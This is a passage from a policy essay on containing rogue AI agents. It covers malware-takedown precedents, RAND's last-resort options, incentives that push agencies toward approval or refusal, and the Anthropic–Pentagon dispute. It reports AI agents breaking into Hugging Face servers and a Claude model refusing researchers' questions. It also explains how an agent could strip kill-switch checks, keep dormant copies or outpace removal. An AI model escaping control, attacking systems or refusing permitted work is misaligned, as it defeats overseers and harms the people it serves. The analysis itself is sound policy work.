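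The FBI kept the operation secret while it was under way because, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, publicity would have given the hackers a chance to change the malware. The command could not reach a computer that stayed offline. PlugX also spread through USB sticks, so an infected stick in storage could later start a new infection.

The makers of Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, adapted it when defenders tried to stop it. The worm infected millions of Windows computers and used the date to generate 250 web addresses a day where it might find instructions. Microsoft and other organisations began registering the addresses in advance. In March 2009 a new version generated 50,000 a day, and infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another. They accepted only updates signed with the makers' secret key, so defenders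 who controlled an address could count infected computers but not order them to remove the worm. The defenders largely stopped the makers from using the infected computers, but many owners never cleaned their machines, and Microsoft still detected Conficker on 1.7 million computers in late 2011.

| Malware | Weakness in the code | Who controlled the channel | Did anyone adapt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
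| WannaCry | Stopped if one web address answered | Hutchins, after registering the address | Yes, within days |
| Emotet | Accepted updates from its servers | Police | Its operators rebuilt it after ten months |
| PlugX | Had a self-delete command | French police | Apparently not during the operation |
| Conficker | None that outsiders could use for removal | Defenders, in part | Yes, within months |

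### The law on deleting other people's software

American officials relied on criminal procedure Rule 41(b)(6)(B), which lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers spread across five or more federal court districts. Under the warrants, deleting PlugX counted as seizing it. Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine. The Justice Department (2021) used the same rule to remove hackers' remote-control programs from Microsoft Exchange email servers. Owners did not have to consent, but officials had to make reasonable efforts to notify them.

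The FBI sought a warrant for the Emotet operation "out of an abundance of caution", because foreign police had replaced the file. Newman's warrant application covers changing the keys and server list but does not mention the uninstaller. Bertram describes a German "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with technical measures and extended to newly discovered systems. A new law allowed Dutch police to hack.

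The American rule might not cover an AI agent that spread without anyone intending it to. The FBI's warrants depended on the crime of knowingly sending harmful code and intentionally causing damage, and a judge might find that nobody had committed that crime. Congress could fix this by allowing such warrants for dangerous software whatever its origin. American warrants also don't authorise the FBI to delete software in other countries, and in the PlugX operation the FBI sent its command only to computers in the United States.

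### Would the same methods work on an AI agent?

A developer could deliberately build a weakness into an agent. For example, the software that runs the model could stop the agent unless it regularly received a signed message from the company. This would work well against a copy that stayed inside that software, but an agent that can write code might remove the check or run its weights in other software. Developers could instead train the model to stop when it reads a secret phrase. That would be harder to remove, but further training might erase the response, and anyone who learned the phrase could also shut down legitimate copies.

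Taking over the command channel may also achieve less against an agent than against ordinary malware, which waits for instructions from people, because each copy of an agent can decide for itself what to do next. Copies still need a channel to cooperate, and defenders could block it or send false messages through it. But OpenAI kept its agents off the service they used as a message board in July for only about a day after testing resumed, even though it ran that service.

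The biggest difference from the malware cases is how quickly a capable agent could respond to removal. Conficker's makers took months to respond to the defenders, and Emotet's took most of a year to return. A capable agent could notice that other copies were disappearing, work out why and change its own software within hours.

An AI agent would have to copy much more data than ordinary malware, which often takes up less than a megabyte. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home connection, compared with about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link between data centres. Just holding the weights in memory would take 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most of the computers in a botnet like Emotet could not run such a model at a useful speed.

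Defenders have fewer places to search if the system needs specialised chips, because most of those chips are in data centres. Whoever pays for the electricity there may notice that the machines are doing work nobody ordered. Large data transfers also leave traces. If the system avoids these problems by sending its requests to a hosted model, the company that runs the model can cut it off.

These limits will weaken as smaller models improve. An agent could also rent computers with stolen money, or hide its computing jobs among a large customer's legitimate ones. Storing a copy is much easier than running one, and Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI system might leave dormant copies on many devices and restart once people relax their controls. If the model is open-weight, an outsider could also restart it from a published copy.

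Defenders have a reasonable chance of stopping the running copies of a large model, especially if they act while it is on a few known clusters. They are much less likely to find every stored copy. Stopping the running copies also gets harder as models get smaller and more capable.

### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if containment had already failed. The paper, from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to both human well-being and the US government. It covers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own.

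The most targeted option is to use another AI against the rogue system. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up their processing power so that the rogue system could not use it. It would need to break into machines and modify itself fast enough to survive there. Vermeer says it should ideally have a kill switch, but the rogue system might find and use it. The other version, "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

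A program built to hunt down a rogue system might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage to infrastructure, but calls them highly speculative. Welchia, a worm that someone released in 2003 to remove another worm, Blaster, and patch the flaw Blaster used, is a discouraging precedent. Its traffic clogged networks, including one belonging to the US Navy.

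A global internet shutdown would try to stop the system from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest "Tier 1" networks withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change.
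- **Shut down the address book.** The domain name system turns names into numerical addresses and depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, once stored copies expired.
- **Disconnect the cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

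Vermeer considers the second method more feasible than withdrawing the routes, but it might harm people more than it harms the AI system. People need names because they can't remember numerical addresses, while a capable system could store the numbers. Disconnecting the cables would be harder to get around, but Vermeer thinks it is probably infeasible, and networks would still reroute traffic. Any successful shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety, industrial controls and the armed forces. It would also leave the existing copies running, and people would have to organise removing them without the internet.

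The third option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected electronics. It can create a field of up to 50,000 volts per metre at the ground, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field about tenfold, and data centres may have similar shielding.

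Each explosion would also strongly affect only a fairly small area, about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be staggered because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

The pulse could wreck the power grids that people would need to survive and fight back, while shielded machines kept working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and that officials would do better to cut the power to the sites where the system is running, if they know where those are.

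Vermeer suggests that officials could combine the options. They would use AI tools first, because those need the internet to reach their targets, then shut down the internet, and use the pulse only as a last resort. But Vermeer concludes that existing methods are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries.

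This is a persuasive argument against relying on a last resort, but it doesn't show that a smaller outbreak would be impossible to stop. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, and says they are probably critical to any wider strategy. These measures would be the obvious place to start if an agent had reached a few dozen servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

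### Rogue agents in a simulated Situation Room

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the President. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, mostly from RAND.

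In the first half, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

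The players' biggest problem was working out who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

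The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. This seems especially worthwhile because the channel would be easy to set up beforehand and very hard to improvise during an attack.

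Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players in every run wanted to shut down vulnerable systems, but they doubted that the government could do it and did not know which systems to shut down first. They also wanted to counterattack, but had no clear way to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

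The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario and chose to focus on loss of control. Four short runs are also too few to predict what a real President's advisers would do. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker is realistic. In July 2026, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI took four days to link it to its own agents, even though OpenAI had the agents' records. A government without those records could take longer, and could suspect the wrong country in the meantime.

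### Who would lead the response?

Gruetzemacher proposes a two-stage response. People would first contain the system by denying it what it depends on, which could include data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. They would then remove the threat before restoring normal service, because a system that was only contained could start spreading again.

For a hostile AI system, the plan has three levels of severity. The lowest includes closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and using AI countermeasures. The middle includes shutting down networks and denying the system computing power, in coordination with other countries. At the highest level, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

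For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. These are cheaper to prepare and easier to reset. But it is hard to tell an accident from a hostile system in time, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. OpenAI's July agents would have been hard to classify, because their attack was deliberate but aimed mainly at learning about a test.

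Somani and colleagues want developers to set clear rules for raising the alarm and practise them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to track computing resources. They divide these tasks among governments, developers and AI safety institutes without putting one agency in charge.

In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping victims, and the Director of National Intelligence's office in charge of intelligence support. This division of responsibilities is a reasonable starting point for responding to rogue agents, since they would also spread by breaking into computers. But none of these agencies is likely to understand the model as well as its developer does. The NSA and CAISI would probably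 know more about its abilities than the three lead agencies, and the armed forces might have to act against servers abroad.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not give officials a way to remove copies from other people's machines. The FBI and its foreign partners have the most relevant experience with this, but their methods would be too slow without preparation. Eleven months passed between the discovery of the PlugX server and the first American warrant. A government plan could shorten that delay by naming one official to coordinate the agencies, preparing warrant applications, and agreeing with other countries and data-centre owners on who may disconnect which machines.

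## What pushes agencies towards approval or refusal?

An agency is likely to approve too much when it gets the credit for success and others bear most of the harm from failure. Suppose approving a system brings a benefit *B*, for which the agency gets all the credit. If the system fails, it does harm *L*, and the agency bears a share *s* of that harm through lost money, careers or public trust. If the chance of failure is *p*, the agency's expected loss from approval is *psL*, so it approves when *p* is below *B*/(*sL*).

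Suppose a system's benefit, *B*, is 1 and the harm if it fails, *L*, is 1,000. An agency that answers for all the harm approves the system if its chance of failure is below 0.1%. If the agency answers for only a tenth of the harm, that threshold rises to 1%, so it would approve a system with a 0.5% chance of failure, which on average does five times as much harm as good.

Superiors may also blame the agency for delay. If *D* is the agency's penalty for refusing a system, the threshold rises to (*B* + *D*)/(*sL*). Conversely, an agency leans too far towards refusal when people blame it for accidents and barely notice its successes.

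| Credit and blame | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|
| All the credit, all the harm | 0.1% |
| All the credit, a tenth of the harm | 1% |
| The same, plus blame for delay worth 4 | 5% |
| A hundredth of the credit, all the harm | 0.001% |
| A tenth of the credit, a tenth of the harm | 0.1% |

The agency in the fourth row would refuse a system with a 0.05% chance of failure, even though the expected benefit is twice the expected harm. The last row has the same threshold as the first, so an agency can decide well without being held responsible for all the harm from a disaster, but its share of the blame needs to match its share of the credit.

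The model also helps explain why some agencies neglect testing. Suppose half of all proposed systems have a 0.02% chance of failure and the other half a 0.5% chance, and a test can tell them apart. An agency that answers for all the harm would refuse an untested system, because the average chance of failure is 0.26%. With the test, it can approve the safer half, so the test is worth an average of 0.4 per system. An agency that answers for only a tenth of the harm would approve both kinds anyway, so the test is worth nothing to it and cutting the testers looks like a saving.

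Officials don't calculate like this, and many care about harm that nobody would blame them for. The model is mainly useful for predicting whether a new rule will push them towards approval or refusal.

### The pressure for speed in the Pentagon

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has given officials more credit for speed and more blame for delay. In a 9 January AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment or estimate either risk. He listed testing and certification, along with slow contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate.

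Hegseth also changed what the department measures. Officials must report each month on how quickly the main AI projects deploy, and they rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A serious failure might show up in the effect on missions, but Hegseth did not ask for a count of failures or near misses.

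He told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute but has its own waiver procedure. Michael also receives the progress reports and is one of three officials who must approve some autonomous weapons before development. Michael is therefore responsible for the pace of fielding, can remove requirements that slow it, and helps decide which weapons go ahead.

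There is a good argument for some of the pressure to approve quickly. Hegseth wants troops to have new models within 30 days of public release, and an approval process that takes a year would leave them with software several generations old. Slow approval can also be dangerous, most obviously when a base has no defence against attack drones.

Under a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, ExecutiveGov reports. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an office doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office. Lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim approvals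 while others complete the paperwork.

Requiring reasons for a refusal is sensible because an unexplained refusal is hard to correct, but ExecutiveGov describes no matching duty to explain an approval. An official who is unsure can therefore avoid extra work by approving. Requiring a signature for both decisions would keep most of the benefit without pushing officials towards either one.

Two days later, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build autonomous systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces. He argued that war was changing faster than the process supporting it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* connects the decision to Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. A dedicated command could learn a lot about these systems and fix their faults quickly.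 But its commander will probably get the credit for delivering them, while troops in other commands will face many of the consequences if they fail. This separation resembles the second row of the table, and the Senate's plan to let the command run its own operational tests would make the problem worse.

Some of the administration's policy favours caution over speed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the June executive order and national security memorandum as a turn towards caution after companies had faced relatively few restrictions. That is a fair reading of the order on testing commercial models, but the counter-drone memorandum and the new command both came later.

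### Fewer testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said this would save about $300 million a year and that some of the office's work was redundant. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang.

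The services' own test agencies do most of the hands-on work, which limits the effect of the cuts. The central office approves their plans, checks their results and reports to Congress. But an agency under pressure to approve a system would be tempted to give up that independent check. The Senate's draft defence act would also add to the office's duties by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt.

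### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon can also influence how cautious its suppliers are. Its dispute with Anthropic began over two bans in the company's terms of use, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million with both bans in place. That autumn, it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

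Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Officials can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

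Pentagon officials objected to a private company limiting what the armed forces could lawfully do. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

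The Pentagon is right that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and a commander can't phone a company in the middle of a battle. Anthropic accepted that the department could hire someone else, and offered to help it switch. The harder question is whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing a term, in addition to declining to buy from it.

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger to national security in the first case and Claude as essential to it in the second.

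On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including those unrelated to military work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the first, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut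 down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in this case covers "any person", whereas the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The dissenting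 judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

Katsas has a point even if Anthropic has no remote access, because a model can learn in training to refuse certain tasks and will still refuse them on the Pentagon's machines. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused researchers' questions at a federal agency. Lin had considered the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Any developer's model might refuse a task unexpectedly. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before use, and checking for refusals in those tests would address the danger more directly than excluding one company.

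Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

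Michael hasn't changed his position. On 20 November he said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account. A supplier's refusal to sell what the department wants is also a good reason to buy elsewhere, but a weak reason to call the supplier a security threat.

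Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that developers will avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A designation of this kind puts the blame for delay on the supplier. Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company might not survive a designation and would have more reason to give in.

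The punishment hasn't eliminated such limits, however. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon may have accepted those terms because they leave it more room for interpretation, or because, as Lin concluded, it objected less to Anthropic's limits than to the company's public criticism. The full contracts, which aren't public, would help settle this.

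The dispute also shows that the Pentagon doesn't always put speed first. It gave up one of the strongest available models, even though that meant losing some time and money, because it worried about who would control the model.

### Promoting and policing the atom

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the United States' wartime bomb programme. In 1954 it also made the commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers.

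The commission's own studies threatened its programme. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst plausible reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When its researchers updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then on order, they found that an accident might kill as many as 45,000. The commission decided not to publish the update and released the papers only in 1973, under pressure from lawyers. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own scientists expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown.

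The commission had some reason to hesitate about publishing the higher figure, which gave little indication of how likely such an accident was. But an agency that did not also promote reactors would have had a much weaker motive to withhold it.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

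Critics later accused the regulator of being too cautious. In 2012 it approved construction of new power reactors for the first time since 1978. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but a regulator that gets no credit for the electricity reactors produce also has little reason to hurry. Separating regulation from promotion removes a bias towards approval but can introduce one towards delay. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

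The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a similar problem, because people harmed by a bad drug are much easier to identify than people who die waiting for a good one. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in exchange for meeting review deadlines, and approvals got faster. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the finding using their own records. If the finding is right, officials may also check less carefully to meet other deadlines, such as the 10 days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons.

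### What secrecy does to blame

Secrecy can protect the public, since an enemy who knew what makes an autonomous weapon fail could cause it to fail. It also reduces the blame an agency can expect. If the public learns about only half of an agency's failures, the agency is blamed for half as much harm, and its threshold in the model doubles.

Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a secret serves. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to withhold its report on a bomber crash that had killed nine people, because officials said it would reveal secret equipment. The judges didn't read the report. When the government declassified it decades later, it contained a good deal about poor maintenance and very little about the equipment.

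Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued. Once a judge and the company's engineers could examine the claim that Anthropic had a way into the Pentagon's models, the government largely abandoned it. If the memorandum had stayed secret, the government might not have dropped the claim. The limits on what CAISI may publish create a similar risk that claims will go unexamined.

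### Is falling behind a rival a safety risk?

Advocates of speed argue that caution can cause a disaster. If the United States holds back a system, a rival with weaker safeguards may build it first and lose control of it, or use it to win a war. They add that a country in the lead has time to work on safety and more influence over the rules that others follow. If they are right, a regulator who counts only the harm from American systems leaves out part of the risk.

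Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 1 if approved and cause harm of 1,000 if it failed. A careful agency should then accept a chance of failure of up to 0.1%. If refusing the system would also raise the chance of a rival's system causing the same harm by 0.5 percentage points, refusal would add 5 in expected harm to the lost benefit of 1, and the agency should accept a chance of failure of up to 0.6%.

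But the rival may hurry and cut corners once it sees the American system. If this adds 0.3 percentage points to the rival's own chance of failure, the threshold falls back to 0.3%. If it adds 0.6 points, the threshold is zero, and approving even a perfectly safe system brings no net benefit. Above 0.6 points, approval would do more harm than good. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a simple model of such a race, in which teams can trade safety for speed. They found that the danger increases with the number of teams, and that it can also increase when teams know more about one another's progress.

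The argument also assumes that officials know how close the rival is, and they have often been wrong. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat left the project when he heard this, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. In the 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy warned of a Soviet lead in missiles, when the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach the United States. Officials have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before most American analysts expected.

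One country's restraint doesn't guarantee that a rival will hold back. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. This supports people who distrust agreements without inspections. However, the Soviet programme gained no obvious military advantage, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its plants in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people nearby. A technology that nobody can contain may harm the country that develops it first.

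A system also has to work to give anyone an advantage. An autonomous weapon that an enemy can trick is worse than a slightly older one that the enemy can't trick. Some testing therefore helps a country compete, and the rivalry argument is weakest when used against tests that would find faults an enemy could exploit.

The effect of a delay depends on what it holds up. Officials drafting Executive Order 14409 reportedly cut the government's 90 days with a new model to 30 because of competition with China. A longer review would have delayed sales and the help that banks and hospitals could get in repairing their software. But the developer could still have trained its next model, and the government could still have used the current one, so the extra 60 days would probably have shortened the United States' lead by less than 60 days.

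The rivalry argument doesn't always support the Pentagon's decisions either. The former officials who supported Anthropic argued that excluding a leading American developer would weaken the country against China. Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of autocratic rivals, but he refused to supply Claude for weapons he thought it couldn't operate reliably.

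## Who is fit to judge?

No existing body is well placed to judge whether a dangerous AI system will stay contained. The people who know a system best usually gain from approving it, and most outsiders see only what its developer shows them. A good judge would need:

- access to the system, its barriers and the records of what it has done
- enough technical skill to find faults that the developer missed
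- independence from everyone who gains from an approval
- the power to stop the work in time
- answerability, so that someone can discover the judge's errors and the judge suffers for them

Doing very well on one of these tests doesn't make up for failing another. A developer can ignore a brilliant evaluator who has no power, and a powerful official who doesn't understand the systems may stop the wrong one.

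### When the builders were the judges

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the theory of the atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen in the air undergo nuclear fusion. If each reaction released enough heat to cause more, the fire could spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument against it in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They assumed a very high rate of fusion and found that the air would still lose heat faster than the reactions could produce it. They still wanted more work on the question because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

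The Los Alamos scientists were right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but their successors at the laboratory underestimated Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it broke up and produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

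The scientists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere and the designers of Castle Bravo all had full access and great skill, and nobody outside the programme could easily have checked their work. But the scientists made pessimistic assumptions where they were unsure, while the designers assumed that an uncertain reaction wouldn't matter. The scientists and their families would also have died if the atmosphere had burned, whereas the people who suffered most from Castle Bravo were islanders and fishermen who had no say in it.

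An AI developer can't copy the atmosphere calculation, because no theory limits what a frontier model will do the way physics limited how much heat the air could gain. AI errors also take longer to discover. The bomb's designers knew almost at once that they had been wrong, while Anthropic took months to find its first hacking incident.

### Judges who could overrule the owner

When a company launches a rocket from a US government range, safety officers who work for the Space Force can destroy it without the owner's consent. They did this in September 2021, when Firefly Aerospace's first Alpha rocket had an engine failure and tumbled out of control over California. Before a launch, the range sets limits on where a failing rocket could come down. The officer only has to decide whether the rocket is about to break those limits, not whether it is well designed. On many newer rockets, an onboard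 computer applies the same rules.

The officers can be independent because radar shows them where the rocket is, so they don't need much from the company during the flight. A sandbox also has a boundary, so an outside body could similarly require an AI test to stop automatically at any unapproved connection, whatever the developer thinks of it. But an agent might hide what it is doing, which a rocket can't, and stopping a test doesn't remove copies that have already left the sandbox. The boundary also doesn't help anyone judge a system that has permission to use the open internet.

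Even a simple destruct system can work more slowly than expected. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the explosives fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

The closest American precedent for a civilian veto over dangerous military research comes from biology. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop work on the most dangerous germs and toxins. A flood the year before had wrecked the plant that sterilised the laboratory's waste water. Inspectors found faults in the replacement system and failures by staff to follow safety procedures. The Army reported that no germs had escaped. Some of the work resumed in November, and the laboratory returned to full operation the following spring.

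The CDC could do this because Congress had required almost every laboratory that holds certain germs and toxins, including military ones, to register, and had let the agency suspend a registration. The CDC didn't have to prove that the Army's research was unwise. The law also made no exception for laboratories that the armed forces themselves considered safe, whereas under Directive 3000.09 the armed forces' own opinion of their safety decides most questions. The Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's own laboratories so that the CDC doesn't judge itself.

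This arrangement would be harder to apply to AI. Biological inspectors have a list of known germs and decades of experience with how they escape. They can check whether a steriliser reaches the right temperature, and germs don't get much better at escaping between inspections. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous models or a standard test of whether a sandbox can contain one. Inspections also failed at another Army site, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which mistakenly shipped live anthrax for about a decade until a private company noticed in 2015.

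### How the candidates compare

The table gives rough judgements about American bodies as they stood in December 2026.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to stop | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Full | High | Very low | Immediate, on their own machines | Mostly in court, after harm |
| Independent evaluators | What the developer allows | High, but few staff | Moderate | None | Mainly reputation |
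| Intelligence agencies | Voluntary before release | High on hacking | Moderate | Only through other agencies | Low, because of secrecy |
| Civilian regulator (CAISI at present) | Voluntary before release | Good, but few staff | Better from companies than from the White House | None | Low while its reports stay secret |
| Military testers | Good for military systems | High on weapons, less proven on AI | Moderate | Mostly advice | To superiors and Congress |
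| Courts and legislatures | Can demand records | Low | High | Great, but slow | Appeals and elections |

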